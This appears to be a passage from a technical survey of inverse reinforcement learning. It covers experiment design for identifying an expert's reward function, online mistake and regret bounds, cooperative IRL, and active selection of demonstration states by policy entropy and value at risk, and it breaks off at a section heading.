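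An expert whose reward function is constant is indifferent between actions, so it might happen to act exactly like an expert with strong preferences in every experiment. No learner can be sure of telling the two apart, and Amin and Singh therefore require a correct answer only when the expert's reward is not constant.

Amin and Singh use the term representational unidentifiability for the ambiguity from units, added constants and the constant reward. Experimental unidentifiability is the remaining ambiguity, between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment but not in any the learner has tried. At the fork, the learner knew what object x was worth, which fixed the units. Its uncertainty about object y was experimental, and a better fork could remove it.

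### Pricing every state with gambles

When the learner can set any dynamics on a fixed set of d states, Amin and Singh's algorithm first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The state the expert chooses is worth at least as much as the other. All the pairs fit into one environment, so a single experiment eliminates half of the candidates, and log₂ d experiments leave only one. The same procedure finds the worst state.

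The learner then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, the expert can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. The gamble is worth p on the canonical scale, so a perfect expert takes it if p exceeds the current state's reward. The learner can therefore find that reward by binary search on p. For a state worth 0.3, the search runs as follows.

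| Chance of the best state | Expert's choice | Range left for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 37.5% | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 31.3% | gamble | 0.25 to 0.313 |
| 28.1% | stay | 0.281 to 0.313 |
| 29.7% | stay | 0.297 to 0.313 |
| 30.5% | gamble | 0.297 to 0.305 |

The learner runs the searches for all the states in parallel, with a different p in each state. It doesn't need to know the expert's discount factor, because staying and gambling each yield a constant expected reward from the next step on.

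With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the learner needs seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to estimate the rewards of the others, or 21 in all. Searching for the best and worst states at the same time reduces the total to 14, because the first round of comparisons separates the candidates for best from the candidates for worst. Fourteen is twice the minimum of seven from the counting argument in the previous section. Doubling the number of states adds one experiment to each search for the best or worst state and none to estimating the other rewards.

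The learner needs only 21 policies because each experiment reveals the expert's action in all 100 states. Finding the best state takes 99 comparisons, finding the worst takes another 99, and estimating the rewards of the other 98 takes seven each, for a total of 884. If the learner saw only one trajectory per environment, it would get one comparison from each, because the expert either stays in its starting state or moves to another and stays there. It would then need 884 trajectories.

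### The same idea in surveys

Economists have long measured utility by letting people choose between lotteries, a method based on the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used a version called the standard gamble to measure how students in Rotterdam valued states of ill health. The students imagined having 20 years left to live and chose between spending them in impaired health and taking a gamble that would give them either 20 years of full health or immediate death. Four choices, with the probability of full health adjusted each time, narrowed down the probability at which a student was indifferent between the two options. That probability is the value of the impaired state, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

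Amin and Singh's gambles work the same way, except that the learner has to discover which states to use in place of death and full health, and the expert acts instead of answering questions. Such gambles are hard to set up in an ordinary environment because, as the previous section explained, behaviour there reflects both a state's own reward and the later rewards it makes reachable. Amin and Singh's learner avoids this problem by designing environments in which the expert stays in a state for good. Such a state leads to no others, so it can serve as a prize in a lottery.

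### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh call their unrestricted experimenter unrealistic because few experimenters can make a mouse jump from one corner of a maze to another with a probability of their choosing. They then consider an experimenter who has a fixed collection of environments. Some experimental unidentifiability may remain even after the learner has tried every environment in the collection. In practice, the aim is to learn as much as possible from a small number of experiments.

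Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the consistent set. If every reward lies between known bounds, the candidates initially fill a d-dimensional box, and each observed policy removes part of it. More generally, the volume is the probability that a reward function drawn from the learner's prior is consistent with all the observations. If the expert is perfect, halving this volume gives one bit of information.

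An observation can only remove reward functions that have not yet been excluded, so it never removes more volume later than it would have earlier. For example, at the fork with five extra steps to x, a walk to x excludes the value 7 for object y. If an earlier fork has excluded 7, the same walk excludes nothing. Functions with diminishing returns of this kind are called submodular. The gain in bits can still grow after some answers, because bits measure the fraction of the remaining candidates that an observation removes, while volume measures the absolute amount.

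Under Amin and Singh's greedy rule, the learner works out, for each available environment, the least volume that any behaviour the expert might still show would remove. It then picks the environment where this minimum is largest. When y is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 7, a fork with equal distances might remove no candidates, a fork with five extra steps removes at least a quarter of them, and a fork with nine removes half whatever the expert does. The rule therefore picks the fork with nine extra steps, and so does expected information gain.

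In larger problems the two criteria can rank environments differently. Suppose one environment splits the candidates into two halves, while another splits them into one group containing half of the candidates and four groups containing an eighth each. Both are guaranteed to remove at least half of the candidates, so the greedy rule ranks them equally. But the expected information gain is one bit for the first environment and two bits for the second.

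The guarantee compares the greedy rule with the best possible strategy. Let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy can be sure to remove with n experiments, and let V be the total volume. Then the greedy rule removes at least OPT_n − ε after

n ln(V/ε)

experiments. To see why, suppose the greedy rule still falls short of OPT_n by some gap. Some environment must then be sure to close at least 1/n of that gap. Otherwise, each environment would have a possible response that closed less than 1/n of it. If the expert gave that response everywhere, diminishing returns would prevent any n environments from closing the gap together, which contradicts the definition of OPT_n. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap, and B steps leave at most (1 − 1/n)^B, which is below e^(−B/n). With B = n ln(V/ε), the remaining gap is at most ε.

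Amin and Singh adapted this proof from *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2010), which covers finite sets of hypotheses. For their own problem, Guillory and Bilmes also proved a hardness result that matches their guarantee up to constant factors.

If ε is 1% of V, the greedy rule needs at most about 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy. But with 100 states, the learner can reach 1% of the volume by shortening the possible range of each reward by only 4.5%, because 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. If ε is instead the volume of a small cube whose sides are 1% of the original ranges, the factor rises to 461. The guarantee is therefore weak for mazes with a hundred unknown rewards, though it is strong for problems with only a few.

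Volume is also an imperfect measure of what the learner knows. Halving the possible range of each of 99 rewards shrinks the volume by a factor of 2⁹⁹ but may leave the hundredth reward completely open. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises a different objection to uncertainty-based objectives, which is that they can lead the learner to spend the expert's time on states that no optimal policy would visit.

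### Ten-by-ten mazes

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the learner could choose which walls to put up. In each of 20 simulations, one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The expert followed an optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.8, and the learner saw the whole policy. The learner had to find the rewarding squares and work out that five of them were worth a tenth as much as the best one. They measured error as the largest difference between the estimated and true reward of any square.

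To choose one reward function from the consistent set, Amin and Singh extended Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule to several environments. For each square, the rule takes the smallest margin by which the expert's action beats an alternative in any of the mazes so far. It then selects the reward function that maximizes the sum of these margins minus a penalty, which is λ times the size of the rewards. With λ near 1, the penalty outweighed the margins and the method began to return the all-zero reward. Amin and Singh used 0.5 and found similar results for much smaller values.

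| How the learner chose its mazes | Error |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule, 25 mazes | 0.27 |
| Better of two random schemes, 25 mazes | 0.97 |
| Best single maze | above 5 |

One random scheme placed each wall with probability one half. The other gave each row and column its own density of walls, which produced more varied mazes. The figure for the single maze is the best result from 100 random mazes, each tried with ten values of λ.

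A learner that found the large reward but overlooked a small one would have an error of at least 1. The random schemes were still doing about that badly after 25 rounds, while the greedy rule had the small rewards roughly right. The greedy rule reached the random schemes' final error after 16 rounds. The difference at 25 rounds is nearly three standard errors, and most of the standard error comes from the wide spread of the random results. With a single maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than half of the largest reward.

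The random schemes also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that typical mazes from these schemes had no new information left to add. The discount factor makes this plausible. An expert on a square worth 1 prefers to stay there only if the square worth 10 is at least 12 steps away or unreachable. Two squares on an open grid are on average less than seven steps apart, so the learner needs walls in the right places to create such a choice.

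The experiment only approximated the rule in the theorem. A grid of this size has 180 places for an inner wall and so 2¹⁸⁰ possible mazes. In each round, the learner drew ten at random, from the scheme with varied densities, and picked the best. Ten draws have a 65% chance of including a maze from the top tenth of that distribution. The learner also estimated volumes from 1,000 reward functions sampled from the consistent set, so it could not distinguish well between mazes that would each exclude more than 99.9% of the set. Such mazes may be common when one observation reveals the best action in 100 squares.

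The guarantee can still hold when choices are approximate. If every step secures at least half of the best available gain, the argument above still works with twice as many experiments. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) develops this kind of theory mainly for average performance, and *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (2012) uses it to train classifiers with few labels. But choosing the best of ten random mazes does not ensure that a step's gain is within any fixed factor of the best available. The evidence for this rule is therefore empirical, from Amin and Singh's experiment, where it beat random mazes by a wide margin. It is unclear how much of that advantage came from adapting to earlier observations, because they did not test a set of good mazes fixed in advance.

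### Experts who slip or misjudge gambles

Amin and Singh's learner assumes a perfect expert, so a single mistake can mislead it permanently. In the binary search, the damage depends on when the mistake happens. If the expert in the example above wrongly stays when offered a 50% chance of the best state, the learner searches between 0.5 and 1 and settles near 0.5 instead of 0.3. A mistake at 31.3% leads it to settle near 0.313, which hardly matters. A Boltzmann-rational expert's mistakes in the binary search are mostly harmless, because it errs most often when two options are close in value. A mistake in the search for the best state can do wider damage, because the learner values all the other states relative to that one.

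Lapses at a fixed rate are a bigger problem. If the expert gets 1% of its choices wrong at random, the chance that all 884 comparisons in the 100-state example are correct is about one in 7,000. Of the 97 students whose answers Lipman and colleagues analysed, 29 gave some health state a lower value than another that was worse in at least one respect and better in none.

Repeating a choice reduces the effect of random slips but not of a consistent bias. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Lipman and colleagues measured both tendencies in each student and corrected for them, which lowered the average value of the mildest health state from 0.75 to 0.51. A learner that assumed these students maximised expected reward, and valued states from their gambles, would have reproduced the whole error. Using delays instead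 of gambles, as at the fork, may not avoid the problem. When the students instead traded years of life for better health, the same state was valued at 0.67 before correction and 0.49 after.

### Policies the learner cannot see

Amin and Singh acknowledge that in many settings an experimenter cannot expect to observe a full policy. Amin, Jiang and Singh add in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this expectation can be unrealistic when the expert cannot reach some states from its starting point.

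The greedy guarantee also covers learners that see only trajectories, but the computation is harder. A trajectory shows the expert's action only in the states it visits, so the consistent set is a union of many pieces, one for each way of filling in the missing actions, and this union may not be convex. In their maze experiments with trajectories, Amin and Singh filled in the missing actions arbitrarily and used only the resulting piece. This makes sampling practical, but the piece may not contain the true reward if the expert would have acted differently in the unvisited squares.

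### Rewards that depend on more than the state

When rewards depend only on the current state, the experimenter can determine them up to scale and an added constant. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the potential shaping from the previous section cannot be detected in any environment with the same discount factor. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this ambiguity by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. This works because the shaping reward v(s) − γv(s′) is the same for every next state only if v is constant, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

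But the restriction must hold for the expert. Suppose the gamble requires an effort that reduces the expert's reward once, by 0.5 on the canonical scale, and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert then turns down some gambles it would otherwise accept, and every state between the worst and the best looks 0.05 more valuable than it is. A learner that allows only state rewards cannot represent this penalty, so it attributes the expert's reluctance to the states.

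### Dynamics that differ from the plan

Amin and Singh assume that the learner's model of the dynamics exactly matches the dynamics the expert faces. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics or discount factor can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that restricting the possible reward functions might weaken these results.

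Amin and Singh's gambles show both the protection such a restriction offers and its limits. If the true chance of reaching the best state is two percentage points higher than the learner thinks, the learner's estimates of what states are worth shift by only 0.02. An error about what happens when the expert tries to stay in a state can shift them far more. Suppose a state is worth 0.30, and an expert who tries to stay there slips into the best state once in 50 steps, while the learner believes that staying always works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner estimates the state's worth at 0.42. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate rises to 0.77, because a patient expert values staying mostly for the chance to slip into the best state.

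## Learning the reward while acting for or beside the human

The experimenter in the previous section can finish learning before anyone relies on the result. An assistant that already works for someone has to act on a reward function it only partly knows, and its actions affect what it can observe.

### A hidden reward on top of a known one

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and colleagues study a learner that carries out a series of tasks for the same person. In each task, the person wants to maximise the sum of two rewards, θ + R. The learner knows the task reward R, which changes from task to task, but has to infer the hidden reward θ, which stays the same. Both rewards depend only on the state, and θ lies between −1 and 1. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ captures what the person considers good driving in any task, such as not boxing in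 neighbouring cars.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs only one environment. One state in this environment is a reference state, which the expert can never leave and where both rewards are zero. In every other state s, the expert can either stay forever or move to the reference state. A perfect expert stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative, so the learner can tell from the choice whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). It can therefore find θ(s) by binary search, adjusting R(s) from task to task as Amin and Singh's learner adjusted the odds of its gambles.

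The learner runs this search in all states at once, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε) tasks to find every hidden reward to within ε. For a precision of 0.01, it needs seven tasks, regardless of the number of states. Amin and Singh's learner needed 14 experiments for 100 states because it first had to find the best and worst states to measure the others against. This learner can skip that step because it measures the hidden rewards against the known task reward.

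The task reward also fixes the scale of θ. Without it, doubling θ does not change the expert's behaviour. But if θ(s) = 0.3 and R(s) = −0.4, the total reward in s is −0.1 and the expert leaves, whereas doubling θ raises the total to 0.2 and the expert stays. Only a constant added to θ remains undetectable. If two hidden rewards θ and θ′ differ by more than an added constant, the task reward R = −θ′ distinguishes them, because it makes an expert with θ′ indifferent between all states, while an expert with θ still prefers some.

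This works only if the person adds R at full weight. Someone who cares half as much about the task as the learner assumes will maximise θ + R/2, which leads to the same behaviour as maximising 2θ + R, so the learner's estimate of θ will be twice as large as it should be. The error is harmless as long as the person gives later task rewards the same half weight.

### Tasks that arrive in any order

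An assistant usually has to take tasks as they come. If the same task comes up every day, it may never identify θ, but it can still aim to make few mistakes. In Amin and colleagues' second setting, the learner proposes a policy for each task and the person checks it. If the policy's regret is at most ε, the person accepts it and demonstrates nothing. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the person shows it the best policy.

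The learner starts with a cube of candidates, which contains every hidden reward between −1 and 1 in each of d states. It encloses the cube in a ball and acts as if the centre c were the true θ. To see what a mistake teaches it, let x be the share of discounted time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and x* the same for the expert's policy. The value of a policy per step is then the reward in each state times the share of time spent there, added up over the states, or (θ + R) · x for short. After a mistake, two inequalities hold:

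(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

The first holds because the learner's policy lost more than ε, and the second because the learner chose the best policy for c. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The task reward no longer appears. The true θ lies on a known side of a hyperplane through c, so the learner discards the other half of the ball. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, moves to the new centre and repeats this after the next mistake.

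Each new ellipsoid also covers some candidates that the learner has just discarded, so the volume shrinks by much less than half. A standard result from linear programming guarantees that each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). For d = 10 this bound is 0.956, so about 15 mistakes (22 × ln 2) are enough to halve the volume.

The number of mistakes is limited because a small region around θ always survives. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so any candidate that a cut removes must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in some state. Comparing the initial volume with the volume of this region, Amin and colleagues find that the learner makes at most

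2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is on the order of d² log(d/ε).

They also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε). In the proof, an adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that, given everything the learner has seen, θ(s) + R(s) is as likely to be positive as negative. The learner can do little better than guess, and each answer halves the range for only one state. A learner that chose its own tasks could ask about all the states at once.

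The two bounds differ by a factor of about d because of the ellipsoid. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar game in which the learner acts on a centre of gravity instead. Grünbaum proved that any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. If Amin and colleagues' learner used the centre of gravity of the remaining candidates, their volume argument would limit it to d ln(4/ε)/0.46 mistakes, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. But a centre of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions, while a short formula gives the next ellipsoid.

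The following figures are for ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.01.

| Who chooses the tasks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Binary search | 7 demonstrations |
| Anyone | Ellipsoid | At most 1,571 mistakes |
| Anyone | Centre of gravity | At most 130 mistakes |
| Adversary | Any | At least 12.5 mistakes on average |

### Few mistakes and small losses

A learner that makes few mistakes can still lose almost εT in total over T tasks, because the person never corrects it if its loss on each task stays just below ε. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore study online regret, the total value lost compared with a learner that knew the hidden reward from the start. In their game, a navigation service recommends a route and then receives the driver's preferred route, whether or not the recommendation was good. One of their algorithms keeps the regret on the order of d log T, and another keeps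 it below a limit that does not depend on T but grows exponentially with d.

*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) achieves d log T regret with a simpler method. It also covers imperfect experts, with additional regret that grows with the square root of the expert's own total loss. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduces the regret to order √d for any number of rounds, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. However, the constant in the proof is about two million, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate.

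In some problems, a learner can be limited to a finite number of mistakes even when any departure from the expert's choice counts as one. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves this for experts who choose whole-number quantities under linear constraints and always have a single best option. In such problems, some reward function makes the expert's choice better than every alternative by at least a fixed margin, so the gap between the best option and the next best cannot keep shrinking toward zero.

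### Corrections from single trajectories

People rarely show a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that acts while the person watches. The person steps in when the learner takes an action whose Q-value is more than ε below the best. They then demonstrate a trajectory from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning of the task might never reach that state.

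A single trajectory is partly random, so a cut based on one could permanently discard the true θ. The learner therefore averages a batch of corrections before each cut. This raises the limit on mistakes to the order of d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the limit.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) extend the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on a fixed context, such as a patient's age and weight. Their version also accepts corrections from several experts whose reward functions differ slightly. When experts can show complete policies, the ellipsoid method has the best guarantee of the methods they compare as ε becomes small. It loses this advantage with sampled trajectories. They conclude that the theory then favours descent methods, which adjust the estimate a little after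 each demonstration and work better with many unknowns.

### Changing only the rewards

Sometimes the learner cannot change the dynamics but can still choose the task reward. Amin and colleagues let it set R = −c, which cancels its estimate c of the expert's reward θ. The expert then acts only on the error θ − c, which is zero everywhere if the estimate is right. On the order of d² log(d/ε) such tasks can identify θ, provided that the possible policies differ enough in where they spend their time. If every policy spends equally long in sunshine, as in the earlier weather example, no task reward can reveal what sunshine is worth. The result also depends partly on chance, because all policies look equally good to the learner once it has cancelled its estimate, and it has to pick one that exposes the error.

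Nine years earlier, Zhang and Parkes (2008) used added rewards in a similar way in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. Their learner has a goal of its own. In their example, parents want a child to come home from school without stopping at the park, and they can offer small rewards along the way, up to a fixed budget. The parents see which way the child walks but do not know how much the child likes the park.

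The parents guess a reward function that fits the child's behaviour so far. They then offer an affordable incentive that, if the guess is right, will lead to better behaviour than any they have yet achieved. If the child does something else, the parents can rule out the guess and a small cube of similar reward functions around it. If the child acts as predicted, the parents have made progress towards their own goal. Each outcome can happen only a finite number of times, so the procedure must eventually stop. It does so when no remaining candidate would allow a noticeable improvement, which may be long before the parents know the child's whole reward function.

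The number of cubes needed to cover all the candidates grows exponentially with the number of states, so the proof gives only a weak guarantee. But in simulations with up to 16 states, the best way of choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average. It picked guesses well inside the consistent set, and incentives that would make the target behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, so a wrong prediction eliminated many candidates. Computation was the tighter limit, because finding the best incentive is NP-hard even when the reward function is known. The time per problem rose from about 20 seconds with 16 states to between four and seven minutes with 20. For the easier case where the parents have one policy in mind, *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program for a known reward and conditions for logarithmic convergence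 when the reward is unknown.

Zhang and Parkes assume that the child responds only to the current offer. A child who expected further offers could stay at the park to get a better one, and the parents would then overestimate how much the child values the park. Amin and colleagues' learner is less vulnerable to such bargaining because it works towards the person's own goals.

### When the learner's policy is part of the environment

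A helper that acts at the same time as the human changes the dynamics the human faces. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a learner and a human who share a reward function that only the human knows. At the start of each episode the learner commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. If the learner's policy is π₁, the human's action b in state s leads to the next state s′ with probability

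P(s′ | s, b) = average of P(s′ | s, a, b) over the learner's action a under π₁

For the human, this is an ordinary environment with one decision-maker. For example, if the learner controls the doors in a building, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a maze for the human to navigate.

The learner's influence determines how much it can find out. If its policies can produce all possible dynamics, then for every reward function there is an environment in which a single optimal response identifies that function up to scale and an added constant. This is consistent with the earlier limit of d log₂ k bits per environment because the right environment depends on the reward function that the learner is trying to find. That environment must also leave the human exactly indifferent in some states, because strict preferences would stay the same after a small change in any state's reward. The learner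 can therefore use the theorem to check a guess about the reward function, but not to find one directly.

Kleine Büning and colleagues' algorithm for a perfect human is simpler. The learner picks a random reward function from the consistent set, commits to its part of the best joint policy for that function, and adds the human's response to its constraints. Its average regret falls to zero if, whenever a reward function leads to a bad joint policy, the human's response to that policy can show that the function is wrong. This condition can fail when, for example, there is a small prize on the left and a large one on the right, and the learner can open only one door. If the learner believes only the left prize exists, it opens the left door. The human then walks left, as they would under either the true or the false reward function, so their response doesn't reveal the learner's mistake.

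In one experiment, the two agents steered a cart through a 7-by-7 grid with three prizes, and the learner could unlock two doors at a time. Within a few episodes, the learner lost much less per episode than one that had seen the human respond only to a single random initial policy. The same happened with a noisy human, when the learner saw only trajectories and did not know β. New environments helped the learner more than further trajectories from the old one. But the experiments included no learner that varied its policy at random, so they do not show how much of the gain came from choosing policies well.

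A noisy human also makes it harder for the learner to plan. Suppose the right turn is worth 5, and a wrong turn is worth 3 if the learner helps afterwards and 1 if it doesn't. With β = 1, a human who expects help takes the wrong turn 12% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24. A human who expects no help takes it 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.07. Refusing to help is therefore better at the start but worse once the human has taken the wrong turn. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for this reason, there may be no policy that is best from every state, and they offer approximate methods because the usual planning methods require such a policy.

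### A human who knows that the learner is learning

So far, the human has done what is best in the task at hand. Someone who knows that a robot is watching and will later act on what it has learned has a reason to behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

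In their example, a paperclip is worth w to the human and a staple 1 − w, and the robot starts out considering every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items of any kind. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever w is below 0.5. Seeing two staples, the robot would conclude that w is 0.25 on average and make 90 more. If w is actually 0.49, these 90 staples are worth 45.9 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one paperclip and one staple, which are worth 0.02 less than two staples but lead the robot to make 50 of each, a gain of 4.1.

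More generally, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − w), and making one item of each kind leads to 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever w lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The example proves that an expert demonstration can be the wrong choice even when the robot expects one, but the gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of w, it adds about 0.27 to a total of 69.

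Teaching changes what the robot should infer. An expert acting alone would make one of each only if w were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes such an expert therefore becomes certain that w is 0.5, which is almost surely wrong, and no later evidence can change this estimate. A robot that assumes the human is teaching infers only that w is between 0.446 and 0.554. If the human makes two staples, it estimates w at 0.22, while the first robot estimates 0.25.

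Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found clearer benefits in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to follow a trajectory closer to what the robot would expect under the true reward function. In one example, it visited both areas of high reward. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations had lower policy regret and more accurate reward estimates.

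Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as moderately noisy. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the human acts randomly. If it assumes the human acts perfectly, it predicts the same trajectory for many reward functions, so the human cannot show it which one is right.

The best pair of policies is hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and extended the model to humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human still taught, and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching. These solutions assume that the human and the robot have coordinated their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an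 agreed policy, and leave open how the two would come to understand each other without one.

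## Choosing where in one environment to ask for a demonstration

A learner that cannot rebuild the environment or set the task reward may still be able to choose where the expert starts. A driving simulator, for example, can put a driver into any traffic situation while the physics and the rules of the road stay the same. The learner uses an acquisition function to score each state by how useful a demonstration from there would be. It asks for a demonstration from the highest-scoring state, updates its beliefs and repeats. The main proposals differ in how they measure usefulness, and some can send the learner back to the same uninformative state indefinitely.

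The fork example shows how much a learner can gain by choosing the starting state. Suppose objects x and y lie at opposite ends of a corridor 20 steps long. Object x is worth 10, object y is worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the expert is perfect. If the expert starts 14 steps from x and six from y, its choice of object gives the learner one bit of information about y's value. A second demonstration, starting 12 or 18 steps from x depending on the first result, identifies the value of y. The learner needs two demonstrations, the same number as when it could build any fork. In a corridor of three steps, however, the expert walks to x from everywhere, so no starting state reveals anything about y's value.

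### Asking where the expert's policy is uncertain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active learning to IRL. Their learner names a state and the expert gives one action there. Uncertainty about the reward function does not belong to any particular state, so they translate it into uncertainty about the expert's policy. The learner samples reward functions from its current beliefs, known as the posterior, and computes the noisy expert's action probabilities under each. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins. If μ(k) is the share of samples for which the probability of action a in state s falls into bin k, the score of the state is

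policy entropy(s) = −(1/|A|) × Σ over a and k of μ(k) log μ(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. The score is high where the sampled reward functions disagree about how the expert would act.

In one of their examples, the expert moves along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, towards the peak of a quadratic reward at 0.15. The learner has already seen the expert's actions at three positions at each end. It then asks about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is close to a binary search.

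On a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, choosing questions by policy entropy took about a third as many expert actions as asking at random to reach the same accuracy. It had no apparent advantage on a 10-by-10 grid where every square had an independent reward. Lopes and colleagues explain the difference by how far an answer generalises. When there is a single goal, an expert's step north makes every goal to the south less likely. With independent rewards, any policy is possible, and an answer in one square gives little information about the best action in another.

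Computation also limited the method. A grid with 100 states needed about 12,000 sampled reward functions, and the learner had to find the optimal policy for each. A variant cut the number of samples to about 70 by first finding the most likely reward function and then sampling only near it. This variant can miss reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well but lie far from the most likely one.

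### Asking where the learner's own policy could fail

Policy entropy takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a state by the policy regret the learner risks there. The learner takes the policy π that is optimal for its most probable reward function and computes

value at risk(s) = α-quantile of V*_R(s) − V_R,π(s)

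Here V*_R(s) is the value of the best policy under reward function R, V_R,π(s) is the value of the learner's policy, and R varies over the posterior. With α = 0.95, the regret from state s has a 95% probability of being below this figure. Once the learner has sampled reward functions from the posterior, it computes the regret under each one, sorts the results and reads off the quantile.

No candidate in the corridor is the most probable, so suppose the learner acts on the average worth of y, which is 4. Each of the four candidates has a probability of 25%, so the value at risk is the regret under the worst one.

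| Steps to x | Steps to y | Information about y | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.81 bits | 0.19 |
| 14 | 6 | 1 bit | 1.43 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 bit | 1.47 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.81 bits | 0.69 |

Choosing by value at risk leads to the same part of the corridor as choosing by information gain, because the learner's policy switches from x to y there and is most vulnerable to error. However, value at risk differs between the starts at 12 and 18 steps, which are equally informative, because a wrong choice loses much less reward at 12.

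Unlike policy entropy, value at risk provides a stopping rule. Brown and colleagues stop asking for demonstrations when the highest value at risk of any state falls below a chosen threshold, which can be a percentage of the best achievable value. The resulting performance guarantee is only as reliable as the posterior, which depends on the model of the expert's mistakes.

In 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, Brown and colleagues found that choosing questions by value at risk reduced policy regret faster than choosing them by policy entropy. In a grid with barriers, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. In a driving simulator, the learner asked about rarer traffic situations as it received more demonstrations.

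They also had a robot learn where to put a vase on a cluttered table. One demonstration has many possible explanations, since the person may want the vase in the centre, near a cup or in any free spot. The robot generated 50 random layouts and asked for a demonstration in the one where its placement had the highest value at risk. Over 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller errors than choosing layouts at random, and the value at risk was an accurate upper bound on the actual worst-case error.

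Brown and colleagues tried a second kind of question, following Cui and Niekum, in which the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. Cui and Niekum choose the trajectory by information gain. The robot learned more per question with that method than with value at risk, but choosing each trajectory took 866 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk.

A learner that uses value at risk can still ask about the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues describe an expert who makes two choices in a row. The first gives a reward of 2 or −2 and the second gives 10 or −10, but the learner does not know which action gives which reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case regret is 22 starting from the first choice and 20 starting from the second, so the learner asks about the first. This lowers its expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, from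 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second choice would have lowered it to 1.

The error arises because the score for the first choice includes the loss from a later mistake, which an answer at the first choice cannot correct. It disappears if the expert gives a whole trajectory from the first choice, because that shows both decisions. Bajgar and colleagues regard value at risk as a strong method, and their experiments support this view.

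### Whole trajectories and the jail

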